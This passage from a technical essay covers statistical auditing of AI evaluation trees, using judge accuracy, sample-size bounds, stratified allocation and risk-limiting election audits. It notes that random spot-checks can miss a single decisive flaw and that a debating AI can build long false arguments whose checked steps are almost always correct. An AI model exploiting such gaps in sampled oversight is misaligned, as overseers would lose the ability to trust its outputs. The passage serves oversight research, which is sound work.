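This calculation requires repeated judgements of the same node to err independently, whereas the union bound holds however errors at different nodes are related. In the puzzle, repeated judgements rarely shared errors. Two runs over 10,000 sampled steps never failed on the same step, and the system discarded overlong or badly formatted responses, which tended to have correlated errors. Each step in the puzzle was a mechanical move, and every prompt spelled out the strategy.

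Judging is harder. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had people label 2,458 criteria for research reports and coding sessions. The best AI judges reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria) of 94.7% on the reports and 89.4% on the coding. Repeated votes by the same judge helped, but nearly all the gain came within three to five votes, because more votes cannot remove a mistake that a judge makes every time. These judges date from spring 2026 and current ones are probably better, but an error rate of 0.022% is hundreds of times lower than the tested judges achieved. The human labels couldn't confirm such a low rate, since two groups of annotators agreed on only 90.4% of the criteria before settling their differences.

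Mixing different judges should help more, but the evidence conflicts. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on the reports and 21% on the coding. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared a fast classifier with three language models. The language models repeated 96% of 84 of the classifier's most confident errors on graded criteria, such as the quality of an essay's grammar, compared with the roughly 50% expected if errors were independent. No jury of judges was significantly more accurate than its best member.

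The kind of criterion probably explains much of the difference. Peng and colleagues kept only criteria with a checkable yes-or-no answer, while graded scales leave room for all the judges to misread the raters' conventions in the same way. Confident errors are also the most likely to be shared. Even an overlap of 16% is too high for independent errors, which would overlap by less than 10% at those error rates. An expert should therefore audit the voted answers directly rather than infer their error rate from that of a single vote.

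### Many trees, or this one

The arguments so far bound how often roots are wrong across many trees. Sampled audits give much less information about whether a particular root is wrong, which is what an editor with a single manuscript needs to know.

Suppose exactly one of the tree's N nodes is bad and its error decides the verdict. If the expert audits n different nodes at random, the chance of auditing the bad one is n/N. For 40 audits of 224 nodes, that is 18%. To reach 95%, the expert would have to audit 213 nodes, nearly the whole tree. The earlier result, that 40 clean audits leave at most 14 bad nodes with 95% confidence, is still true, but it doesn't rule out a wrong verdict, because a single bad node can cause one.

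The same audits can be strong evidence about the population. Suppose the editor's firm step-audits 40 random nodes in each of 335 books, again about 13,400 audits, and finds nothing. If 5% of the roots were wrong, each tree with a wrong root would contain at least one bad step, and 40 audits would have at least an 18% chance of finding one. Across 335 books, the chance of finding nothing would be just under 5%. So the firm can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of roots are wrong, on the usual assumption about sound steps. There could still be a dozen wrong verdicts among the 335, and the audits would not show which ones they are.

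The 40 clean audits of a particular book also add little to the editor's confidence in it. If the chance of a single decisive error in that book was 5% before the audits, it is 4.1% after them. Nearly all the editor's confidence comes from the record of the other books, and that record applies to this book only if it resembles them.

The difficulty also arises in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. *Debate update* describes long arguments for false conclusions in which any checked step is "almost always correct", while every step of an honest argument is correct. Checking random steps distinguishes the two only if one of those steps contains the flaw.

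### Random checks during training

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has defended a guarantee about averages for a scheme called iterated amplification. Leike and colleagues consider recursive reward modelling an instance of this scheme. A model A learns to answer questions. A slower process, Amplify(A), answers harder questions by calling A many times on subquestions. Amplify(A) also evaluates a random sample of its calls to A, and A learns from the results. The arithmetic would be the same if an unaided expert did the evaluating.

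The guarantee concerns *regret*, the gap between a learner's performance and that of the best model in some comparison set on the same inputs. In standard online learning, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains, the learner receives an input, acts, and then finds out the correct action. The goal is for average regret per step to approach zero as the number of steps grows. Christiano argued in an online exchange with the writer Wei Dai that the learner doesn't need feedback on every call. If a random fraction x of calls receives feedback, those calls contain on average a fraction x of the total regret. Multiplying a limit on the regret in those calls by 1/x therefore gives a limit on the total.

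In a hypothetical example, 1% of calls receive feedback and the total regret on those calls cannot exceed 50, so the expected total over all calls cannot exceed 5,000. If each unit of regret is one faulty step, then over ten million calls the average error rate is at most 0.05% per call. For a tree of 224 nodes, the union bound on the chance of at least one faulty step is about 11%.

Wei Dai objected that such a limit may not protect later inputs. If the regret so far is 1,000 below the proven limit, the model could get the next 1,000 answers wrong without exceeding it. Those failures might come after deployment, when the inputs have changed and human feedback is too slow to keep up with the AI. Christiano agreed that 1,000 bad answers in a row were possible, and that a system trained for a while and then deployed could perform arbitrarily badly until it received corrective data. He added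 that training could not use up the remaining regret in advance, because that would require finding every mistake the model can make. He was hopeful that breaking questions into simple enough pieces would keep the lowest-level model reliable on new inputs, but he had no formal guarantee.

He argued in his defence that an average is good enough for some jobs. He wanted to use Amplify(A) to test repeatedly whether another model is robust. If Amplify(A) fails 10% of the time, a tenth of the tests are wasted, but the others can still find the problem. An editor who can correct a bad summary next week can likewise accept an average. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* studies the opposite case, in which the payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The learner never observes this payoff, because in the real world people see only whether the catastrophe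 happened.

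## How many audits are needed, and at which levels?

Once the editor has chosen a tolerable error rate, the expert needs to know how many nodes to check and how to divide the checks among the four levels of the tree. In the simplest case, no audit finds an error.

### When every audit is clean

Suppose that a share p of nodes is faulty and that the expert draws n nodes at random from a very large collection. One audit comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and all n do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expert wants this probability to be at most 5%, so that an error rate of p or more would rarely pass unnoticed. Writing δ for the 5% and solving for n gives:

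n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1%, that is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, which the expert rounds up to 299.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits, 95% confidence | Clean audits, 99% confidence | Audits at 95% if one finds a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
| 0.022% | about 13,400 | about 20,600 | about 21,300 |

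Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more audits, while ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

After n clean audits, the upper limit on p is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 patients without complications. For 40 clean audits the rule gives 7.5%, where the full formula gives 7.2%. For ten it gives 30% instead of 26%, so it overestimates the limit, which is the safer error.

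The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of AI models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts, is large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, which takes 299 clean results. But it is nearly useless for telling rarer harm rates apart. A model that misbehaves on 0.1% of prompts is 77% as likely to pass all 520 as one that misbehaves on 0.05%.

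### When the expert finds a fault

With k faults in n audits, the expert looks for the error rate at which k or fewer faults would turn up only 5% of the time:

(sum over i from 0 to k) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n audits fail. The solution is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, upper limit. When k = 0, it reduces to the clean-sample formula. One fault in 59 audits raises the limit from 5% to 7.8%. With 300 audits, the limit is 1.0% for no faults, 1.6% for one and 2.6% for three, although the observed rate with three faults is 1%.

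The expert has to choose the number of audits in advance, unless they use a method designed for stopping as results arrive. Stopping at 59 audits if all are clean, but continuing to 93 if one has a fault, would raise the chance of wrongly accepting a 5% error rate to about 7.5%.

The textbook error bar, which uses the normal distribution, is a poor substitute for the exact limit. Its width depends on the observed error rate, so it shrinks to zero when the sample contains no errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show this happening on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

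They prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves much better in small samples, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. That is reasonable for reporting a benchmark score, but an auditor who has promised to be wrong at most 5% of the time should probably use the exact interval. The one-sided Wilson limit for 59 clean audits is 4.4%. If the true error rate is 4.5%, all 59 audits will be clean 6.6% of the time, so the auditor will wrongly claim a rate of at most 4.4% more often than the promised 5%.

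A smaller problem is that statistical software often reports a two-sided interval by default, with a 2.5% risk of error at each end. For 59 clean audits, this makes the upper limit 6.1% rather than 5%.

### When there are few nodes to draw from

The formula assumes a collection so large that removing one node makes no difference. Inside a single tree, every clean node leaves fewer places for the faults to be. If a tree has N nodes and the expert wants to rule out D or more faulty ones, a good approximation for a clean sample is:

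n ≈ (1 − δ^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

With N = 224 and D = 15, this gives 39.3, which matches the earlier result for 40 clean audits. Without the correction, the limit would have been 16 faulty nodes instead of 14.

The correction matters more at levels with few nodes. If an expert audits ten of the 20 nodes at height 1 and finds no faults, then with 95% confidence at most three of the others are faulty. That is 15% of the level, compared with 26% from the uncorrected formula. If the expert audits all three nodes at height 2, finds no faults and never misses one, the error rate at that level is zero, but the uncorrected formula would still allow a rate of up to 63%.

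The expert can use the correction only for claims about the nodes in the pool, and must use the uncorrected numbers for a claim about next year's books.

### Why a plain random sample neglects the top

Suppose the expert can do 300 audits on 100 trees, which contain 22,400 nodes in total. A simple random sample, or one that gives each level a share proportional to its size, would consist almost entirely of leaves. The table compares this allocation with an equal split across levels. Each limit applies to one level separately and assumes that all audits at that level are clean.

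| Height | Proportional audits | Limit if clean | Equal audits | Limit if clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | 268 | 1.1% | 75 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 27 | 10.5% | 75 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 53% | 75 | 3.9% |
| 3 (root) | 1 | 95% | 75 | 3.9% |

The 300 clean audits in the proportional sample put the error rate across all nodes below 1%. But the 100 roots make up only 0.45% of the nodes, so every root could be faulty without contradicting that bound. The sample therefore gives little assurance to an editor who reads only the root summaries.

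With the equal split, the expert makes four claims, each with a 5% risk of being false, so the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. The usual remedy is to divide the risk, allowing 1.25% per level, which raises each limit from 3.9% to 5.7%. Lowering the limits back to 3.9% takes about 110 audits per level, or 440 in total.

The expert can avoid the correction by committing in advance to one joint claim, that every level's fault rate is below 3.9%, and making it only if all 300 audits are clean. If any level had a higher rate, its own 75 audits would all be clean less than 5% of the time, so the joint claim needs no correction. But a single fault at any level rules out the claim, and the expert must then use the corrected limits.

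Equal allocation has a precedent in the book-summarising system. When Wu and colleagues collected labels from whole trees, they picked a random depth (the number of levels below the root) and then a random task at that depth. In the rounded tree, each level would receive an average of 75 of the 300 draws, and the root would be 200 times as likely to be drawn as any particular leaf.

They were choosing tasks for training, which is a different problem from choosing tasks to audit. For reinforcement learning, they used a related rule that made only about a third of the tasks leaves, and they later suspected that this was too few. Their best model trained on full trees lost some quality at the lower heights while improving higher up, but they weren't confident in this explanation because a later model got worse at every height. An audit doesn't change the model, so an expert can sample the top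 heavily without this risk.

When combining the results, the expert has to correct for the nodes' unequal chances of being sampled. Suppose, with invented figures, that the step error rate is 1% at the leaves, 2% at height 1, 5% at height 2 and 10% at the root. A sample with the same number of nodes from each level would contain about 4.5% faulty nodes, nearly four times the true share of 1.2%. The expert therefore calculates the error rate at each level and weights it by the level's share of all nodes. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, call the result the stratified human mean. A *stratum* is any group, such as a level, from which the expert draws a separate sample.

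### Dividing the hours

An equal split treats the levels as equally important, equally variable and equally quick to audit, which they are not. Statisticians have a standard rule for unequal cases, which extends a result published by Jerzy Neyman in 1934:

n_h ∝ W_h × S_h / √c_h

Here n_h is the number of audits at level h, and W_h is that level's weight in the quantity the expert is estimating. S_h is the standard deviation of the audit results at that level, which is √(p(1 − p)) for pass-or-fail audits with error rate p. c_h is the effort one audit takes, for instance in minutes.

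The rule comes from comparing how much one more audit at each level would reduce the variance of the estimate. That variance is the sum of W_h²S_h²/n_h over the levels, so an extra audit at level h reduces it by about W_h²S_h²/n_h². Dividing by c_h gives the reduction per minute. If this is larger at one level than at another, the expert should move time to that level until the reduction per minute is the same at every level. Setting the reductions equal and solving for n_h gives the rule.

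This worked example uses the invented error rates above and assumes 40 hours of an expert's time. Each leaf audit takes four minutes, roughly the time Wu and colleagues' labellers needed to read a passage and compare two summaries of it. The other audit times are invented, as are the shares of errors that would change the verdict at the root.

| Height | Error rate | Minutes per audit | Errors that change the root | Audits to estimate all step errors | Audits to estimate root-changing errors | Audits if all levels matter equally |
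|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4 | 2% | 465 | 125 | 48 |
| 1 | 2% | 9 | 10% | 44 | 59 | 45 |
| 2 | 5% | 9 | 50% | 10 | 69 | 71 |
| 3 | 10% | 16 | 100% | 4 | 47 | 73 |

If the expert wants the average number of step errors per tree, W_h is the number of nodes at each level: 200, 20, 3 and 1. The leaves get most of the weight, and the resulting sample is close to proportional.

To estimate the average number of errors that change the root, the expert multiplies each level's count by the share of its errors that do so. The weights become 4, 2, 1.5 and 1. For the leaves, S is √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.0995, so W × S / √c is 4 × 0.0995 / 2 = 0.199. The same calculation gives 0.093 at height 1, 0.109 at height 2 and 0.075 at the root. Scaling all four up until the audits fill 40 hours gives the numbers in the table. The number of root audits rises from four to 47, with the same tree, expert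 and error rates.

Using the wrong allocation wastes many audit hours. On these figures, there are 0.255 root-changing errors per tree. The allocation designed to estimate that number does so with a standard error (the typical size of a sampling error) of 0.08. The allocation designed to count all step errors estimates it with a standard error of 0.19, and would need almost six times as many hours to match the first. So the editor should decide what the audit is for before anyone draws a sample.

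### When the spread is a guess

The rule requires S_h, which depends on the error rates that the audit is meant to measure. A common solution is a pilot, in which the expert audits a few nodes at each level, estimates S_h and then allocates the remaining time. But a pilot can miss rare errors. If 1% of leaves are faulty, a pilot of 20 leaves finds no faults 82% of the time. The estimated S_h for leaves is then zero, and the rule assigns them no further audits.

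Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied this problem for experiments that compare two groups. They found that an allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an equal split, particularly if outcomes vary by similar amounts in both groups or if rare, extreme values account for much of the variation. The second condition fits audits that fail one time in a hundred, because the rare failures account for much of the variation in their results.

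Predicting the spread instead of measuring it is also risky. Liu and colleagues predicted it from an AI judge's scores for 19 question-answering systems. Compared with proportional sampling, the mean squared error fell by 49.5% in the best case and rose by 71.7% in the worst. In the worst case, the judge gave one group of answers almost perfect scores, so the rule cut that group's human checks from 25 to five. People accepted only 77% of that group's answers. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling.

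They were estimating an overall average, for which proportional sampling is a sensible default, though it would be a bad one for an editor who cares about the root. But the same caution applies to any allocation that relies on guessed error rates, and the possible gains are often modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compared several allocations on a question-answering benchmark. Equal and proportional splits both had about 91% of the mean squared error of plain random sampling, and the approximate Neyman rule had about 84%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports that unequal sampling saved at most 12.9% of human reviews in a comparison of two strata.

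One alternative is to revise the allocation as results come in, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) does with an algorithm that tracks the remaining uncertainty about each stratum's spread. A simpler precaution is to set a minimum number of audits for every level. In the example, 29 audits at each level would take about 18 hours and put an upper bound of 10% on the error rate of any level where they found no errors. The expert could then use the rule to divide the other 22 hours among the levels.

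When an expert expects to find no faults, a low upper limit on errors is more useful than a precise estimate. If every audit finds no faults, the 95% upper limit on root-changing errors per tree is about three times the largest value of W_h / n_h at any level, because in the worst case all the undetected faults are at the level where that ratio is highest. The best plan is therefore to make the ratios equal by auditing each level in proportion to W_h, regardless of what the audits cost or how much their results might vary.

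For 40 hours of auditing, that means checking 151 leaves, 76 nodes at height 1, 57 at height 2 and 38 roots. If the audits find no errors, there are fewer than 0.08 root-changing errors per tree, so at most 8% of roots are wrong because of step errors. Auditing 75 nodes at each level would take 47.5 hours and give a weaker limit of 16%.

This calculation treats the whole sample as one test. Calculating a separate corrected limit for each level and adding them up would give 45% from the same 40 hours of clean audits, because adding the limits means assuming the worst at all four levels at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three limits compounds their pessimism.

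### Many audits from one book

Audits from the same tree often repeat information, although the discussion so far has assumed that each audit adds something new. The evaluators may misread a novel with an unreliable narrator in dozens of places, but get everything right in a simple adventure story. After ten clean audits of the adventure story, an eleventh adds little to what the expert knows about the evaluators in general.

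The *design effect* measures the loss. If the expert audits m nodes in each tree, the variance of the estimated error rate is larger than for independent audits by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how much more alike results are within a tree than between trees. It is 0 if knowing one node's result doesn't help predict the others in its tree, and 1 if the nodes in each tree all pass or all fail. The effective sample size is the number of audits divided by the design effect.

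If audits from the same tree have a correlation of 0.1, 30 audits from each of ten trees have a design effect of 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. These 300 audits carry as much information as about 77 independent ones. Three audits from each of 100 trees are equivalent to 250 independent audits. With one audit from each of 300 trees, all 300 are independent, whatever the correlation within trees. At a correlation of 1, the 300 audits from ten trees would be equivalent to only ten. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same extreme in medicine, where there would be no point in measuring more than one patient in a practice if all its patients were identical.

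Auditing a single tree has a ceiling. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of judgements from one group that match n₀ independent ones:

n = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, it takes 81 audits of one tree to match nine independent audits, and no number of audits of that tree can match ten independent ones.

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for step errors in evaluation trees, and figures from other fields vary widely. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations between 0 and 0.20. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule, and the correlation within a rule is about 0.9. The design effect is around 40, so the benchmark is only as informative as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation raises its margin of error from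 1.2 percentage points to 7.5, which makes three leading models statistically indistinguishable. Leaves from one book are presumably less alike than 45 variants of a single question, though this is a guess.

The correlation also depends on what the expert counts. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes a dataset of 1,000 rows, grouped by document, that was equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Fatal errors might similarly cluster in a few books while trivial ones are spread evenly, so the expert can't use a ρ measured on one kind of error for another. If the sample contains no errors, the expert can't estimate ρ, because every result is the same.

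Even with a good value for ρ, putting the effective sample size into the clean-sample formula gives only a rough limit, which is 3.8% for the 77 effective audits from the ten trees above. The design effect describes variance, and *The Exceedance Design Effect* cautions that it is not an exact replacement for the sample size in a guarantee. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, ran simulations with several texts per author and found that accurate intervals also needed an adjustment for the small number of authors. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for grouped questions still gave unreliable intervals with little data. If the expert needs a firm guarantee, drawing one node per tree avoids the problem.

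Spreading audits thinly has its own cost if the expert must get to know each book first. Wu and colleagues faced a version of this. By asking labellers for three comparisons of summaries of the same passage, they cut the reading time per comparison from 2.5 minutes to about 0.8, and accepted more correlated data in return. For audits, the number per tree that gives the most precision for the time is:

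m = √( (C / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ )

C is the time needed to become familiar with a new book, and c is the time for each audit after that. If C is 20 minutes and c is five minutes (both invented), and the correlation is 0.1, the expert should audit six nodes per book. With the same times and the correlation found in *DiagnosticIQ*, the expert should audit one node per book.

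## When may an audit stop, and what do election audits teach?

The plans described so far fix the number of audits in advance. Experts would often rather decide as they go, stopping early after many audits without a fault or continuing when they find one. Election officials can do this with a *risk-limiting audit*, in which they check paper ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the voting machines named the right winner. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot. The statistician Philip Stark set out the idea in 2008, and 16 US states use it, according to *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026).

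### From paper ballots to a decision

The procedure, as Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, describe it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials keep the paper ballots secure and check that nobody has added, removed or altered any.
2. They draw up a *ballot manifest*, a list of how many ballots each box holds, and compare its total with the reported results.
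3. They draw ballots from the manifest at random, in public, so that nobody can predict or steer the choice.
4. People read the drawn ballots and update a running test of the hypothesis that the reported winner actually lost.
5. If the evidence against that hypothesis becomes strong enough, the audit stops and the result stands. Otherwise the officials draw more ballots, if necessary until they have counted them all, and the hand count replaces the reported result.

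The test starts by assuming that the reported result is wrong (the *null hypothesis*), so the burden of proof is on the reported winner. If the evidence is weak or ambiguous, auditors count more ballots rather than confirm the result.

The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the reported outcome is wrong, whatever made it wrong. Lindeman and Stark warn against reading it as the chance that a confirmed outcome is wrong. If the machines always named the wrong winner, an audit with a 5% risk limit would confirm at most one in 20 outcomes, but every outcome it confirmed would be wrong.

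The audit also does not estimate an error rate. In 2008, California voters cast 13.7 million ballots for president, and the machine count gave Barack Obama 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that a sample of about 97 ballots could have confirmed Obama's win at a 10% risk limit. That sample would have measured his share only to within about ten percentage points, and it could not have been used to estimate how often the machines misread a ballot.

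### Why repeated looks need a different test

An ordinary 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the auditor looks at the data once. Each further look raises that chance. Suppose a race is exactly tied, and an auditor runs the test at ten evenly spaced points, stopping as soon as a result significantly favours the reported winner. The auditor has about a 17% chance of confirming the false win. An auditor who kept sampling and testing indefinitely would be certain to confirm it eventually.

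The remedy can be understood as a bet. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets, ballot by ballot, that the reported winner won. In Lindeman and Stark's example, the machines report that this candidate received 60% of the vote. The auditor multiplies the stake by 1.18 for each valid vote for the reported winner and by 0.82 for each valid vote for anyone else. In a tied race, both kinds of vote are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. If the reported winner lost, the stake shrinks on average.

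A sequence of this kind, which never goes below zero and which nobody can expect to grow if the null hypothesis is true, is a *test martingale*. (Strictly, it is a martingale at the tie and a supermartingale if the winner lost.) Ville's inequality limits how often one can become large:

chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

A player making fair bets can turn 1 into 20 at most one time in 20, because otherwise the bets would be profitable on average. With a 5% risk limit, the auditor can therefore stop and confirm the result whenever the stake reaches 20, however often they have checked it. The chance of a false confirmation is usually highest at an exact tie, as *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) notes, so a bet that is fair at a tie covers the worst case.

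Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, turn such tests into a *confidence sequence*. They run one test for every possible value of the winner's true share and keep the values that no test has rejected. With a 5% error level, the resulting range has at least a 95% chance of containing the true share at every point in the audit, not only at a point chosen beforehand. The audit can stop when the lower end of the range passes one half. Officials can keep sampling for more assurance without raising the risk, or switch to a full count at any time.

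This flexibility requires few or no extra audits from an expert checking nodes. To rule out an error rate of 5%, the expert could bet the whole stake on each node being correct. Each clean audit would multiply the stake by 1/0.95, so the stake would pass 20 after 59 clean audits, the same number of audits as in a fixed plan. But a single fault would wipe out the stake. Betting slightly less requires a few more clean audits but leaves part of the stake to continue with after a fault.

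### Reading ballots afresh, or checking the machine's reading

In a *ballot-polling* audit, people read the sampled ballots and ignore how the machines read them. In a *ballot-comparison* audit, they compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of that ballot. The sample size in both depends mainly on the *diluted margin*, m, the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast.

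For polling, with risk limit α, the expected number of ballots is roughly:

n ≈ 2 ln(1/α) / m²

With well-chosen bets, the logarithm of the stake grows by about m²/2 per ballot, and the audit can stop when it reaches ln(1/α). At a 5% risk limit, this takes about 6/m² ballots.

A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots. If the machines recorded a loser's vote as a vote for the winner, correcting it reduces the lead by two. So for the outcome to be wrong, the machines must have misread at least m/2 of the ballots. Ruling out an error rate of m/2 takes about ln(20) / (m/2), or 6/m, clean comparisons. The usual rule adds 4% so that the audit can survive a fault:

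n ≈ 6.2 / m

Both formulas agree with published figures. Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)*, calculate that a 20% margin takes 31 clean comparisons at a 5% risk limit, as the formula predicts. For a 1.8% margin and a 10% risk limit, they give 263 comparisons or about 14,000 polled ballots, where the formulas give 266 and 14,200. The polling formula is too optimistic when the auditor bets cautiously. For a winner with 52% of the vote, Lindeman and Stark expect 3,860 ballots instead of the predicted 2,900, because their version deliberately allows for a true share a point below the reported one. (They also mention a sample of 6.2/m, but for a 10% risk limit with one small error in the sample. Without errors, their figure is 4.8/m.)

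Finding an error that helped the winner makes a comparison audit longer. If the machine recorded a blank ballot as a vote for the winner, Lindeman and Stark's rule requires another 1.4/m ballots. If it gave the winner a vote that belonged to a loser, the rule requires another 7/m, which is 35 more ballots at a 20% margin (m = 0.2). Errors that hurt the winner shorten the audit. An auditor who sorts the drawn ballots by location to save walking has to check the whole batch before deciding whether to stop, because otherwise the first locations would count for too much. An expert who draws 30 leaves and reads them in chapter order should likewise read all 30 before deciding.

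### What happens in real elections

Georgia's 2022 audit shows how much the unit of sampling matters. Its auditors counted whole batches by hand, more than 231,000 ballot cards in all. Stark's (2023) ONEAudit method would have needed about 1,300. It compares single ballots with records constructed to match each batch's total, so it works even where the machines kept no usable record of each ballot. Lindeman and Stark remark that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts. Auditing many nodes from one book is inefficient for the same reason.

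Georgia went further in November 2026. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports a hand count of over a million ballots covering 20 contests. A risk-limiting audit doesn't depend directly on the match rate in the headline, because the margin of victory also matters. Errors on 0.02% of ballots could overturn a win by 0.02%, but not a win by 12 points, like the one in the Texas Senate race that officials began auditing the same month.

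In Colorado in 2018, counties with about 98% of active voters had machines that let auditors compare individual ballots with their machine records, while the rest could only poll ballots. SUITE combines the two methods in one audit. In a race with 110,000 ballots and a lead of 1.8%, or 1,980 votes, the outcome is wrong only if errors inflated the lead by at least 1,980 votes in total. Those errors could all be in one group of counties or be split between the two in any proportion. For each possible split, SUITE tests whether each group could contain its share of the error and combines the results into one p-value. The audit stops only if it can reject every split. In simulations where the reported results were correct, 700 comparisons and 500 polled ballots were enough to stop the audit 94% of the time at a 10% risk limit.

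An evaluation tree can have the same mixture, with a logged verdict for every leaf in some branches and only a total in others. SUITE also avoids needlessly adding up a separate worst case for each level. If the expert adds audits in stages, the test inside each group must be sequential, or the risk can rise well above the limit.

Examining the sampled ballots can be a small part of an audit's work. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, estimate that making the ballot manifest takes 95% to 99% of the audit time in large states at moderate margins, because officials have to handle every ballot to count them. They propose starting from the machines' own batch counts, checking those against rough independent estimates (from weighing the boxes, for instance), and counting a few randomly chosen batches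 exactly. In their model of California at a 3% margin, this cuts the time by a factor of 438 for comparison audits and 27 for polling audits.

They also reverse the direction of the comparison. Many machines shuffle ballots to protect secrecy, so finding the paper that matches a given record can mean searching a whole box. In their *direct ballot selection*, officials draw a sheet of paper at random, read the number printed on it and look up the matching record. But if several sheets carry the same number, they all lead to one accurate record, and somebody could invent other records that no sheet leads to. The audit also tests for repeated numbers to prevent this. For Connecticut at a 1% margin, direct selection requires 55% fewer ballots than polling.

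### Auditing 1,000 verdicts

Suppose an evaluation asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions about a novel, each at its own leaf, and the novel passes if most of the answers are yes. The parts of an election audit then have obvious counterparts:

| Election | Evaluation |
|---|---|
| paper ballot | the text that a leaf's question is about |
| machine's record of the ballot | the AI evaluator's logged answer |
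| ballot manifest | the list of all leaves |
| reported winner | the verdict at the root |
| margin | the lead of yes over no, as a share of all leaves |
| hand count | an expert's answers to all 1,000 questions |

The number of audits needed at a 5% risk limit depends on how close the result was. The comparison figures assume the expert finds no faults.

| Yes–no split | Diluted margin | Polling | Comparison | Comparison, drawing only from the yes answers |
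|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 20% | about 150 | 31 | 17 |
| 55–45 | 10% | about 600 | 62 | 31 |
| 52–48 | 4% | all 1,000 | 156 | 72 |
| 50.5–49.5 | 1% | all 1,000 | about 620 | 227 |

The last column is for auditing only the yes answers, since a wrong "no" can't have helped the novel pass. Ottoboni and colleagues describe drawing batches of ballots in proportion to the most harm that errors in them could do, which is zero for a ballot already recorded for the loser. At 505 to 495, the result changes only if at least five of the 505 yes answers are wrong. If five are wrong, an audit of 227 yes answers drawn at random without replacement would miss all five just under 5% of the time. This version allows no errors, so if the expert finds a single wrong yes, they have to do the full count.

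The number of leaves hardly matters when the margin is wide. An evaluation with 100,000 questions and a 60–40 result also takes 31 comparisons to audit. Sampled audits can settle the verdict on a particular tree if only a large number of errors could change it, unlike the editor's verdict, which depended on a single bad node.

The 31 clean audits are still weak evidence about the AI evaluator's accuracy, since they are compatible with an error rate of 9%. They are enough for an editor to decide whether this novel passed, but deciding whether to trust the evaluator next year requires the larger samples described in the previous section.

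No published proposal seems to apply risk-limiting audits directly to AI evaluation. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It has experts check a fixed set of 33,403 labels on wildlife records from Kenya, which determine conservation payments. The experts' corrections lowered the biodiversity score from 8.16 to 4.94. The audit uses a confidence sequence, so the experts can stop whenever the estimate is precise enough. It took a median of 603 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee.

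Lin and colleagues estimate a quantity instead of confirming an outcome, but their method would need little change to become a risk-limiting audit. Experts would check labels until the whole interval was above or below a payment threshold, even if that meant checking every label. Gao and colleagues also let auditors of AI judges stop at any time, but their method is for a stream of new cases instead of a fixed list. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, it needed about 870 human labels to narrow the range for the average human verdict to ten percentage points, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

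### Where a tree differs from an election

The guarantee depends on conditions that elections mostly meet by design. An evaluation tree meets some of them easily and others hardly at all.

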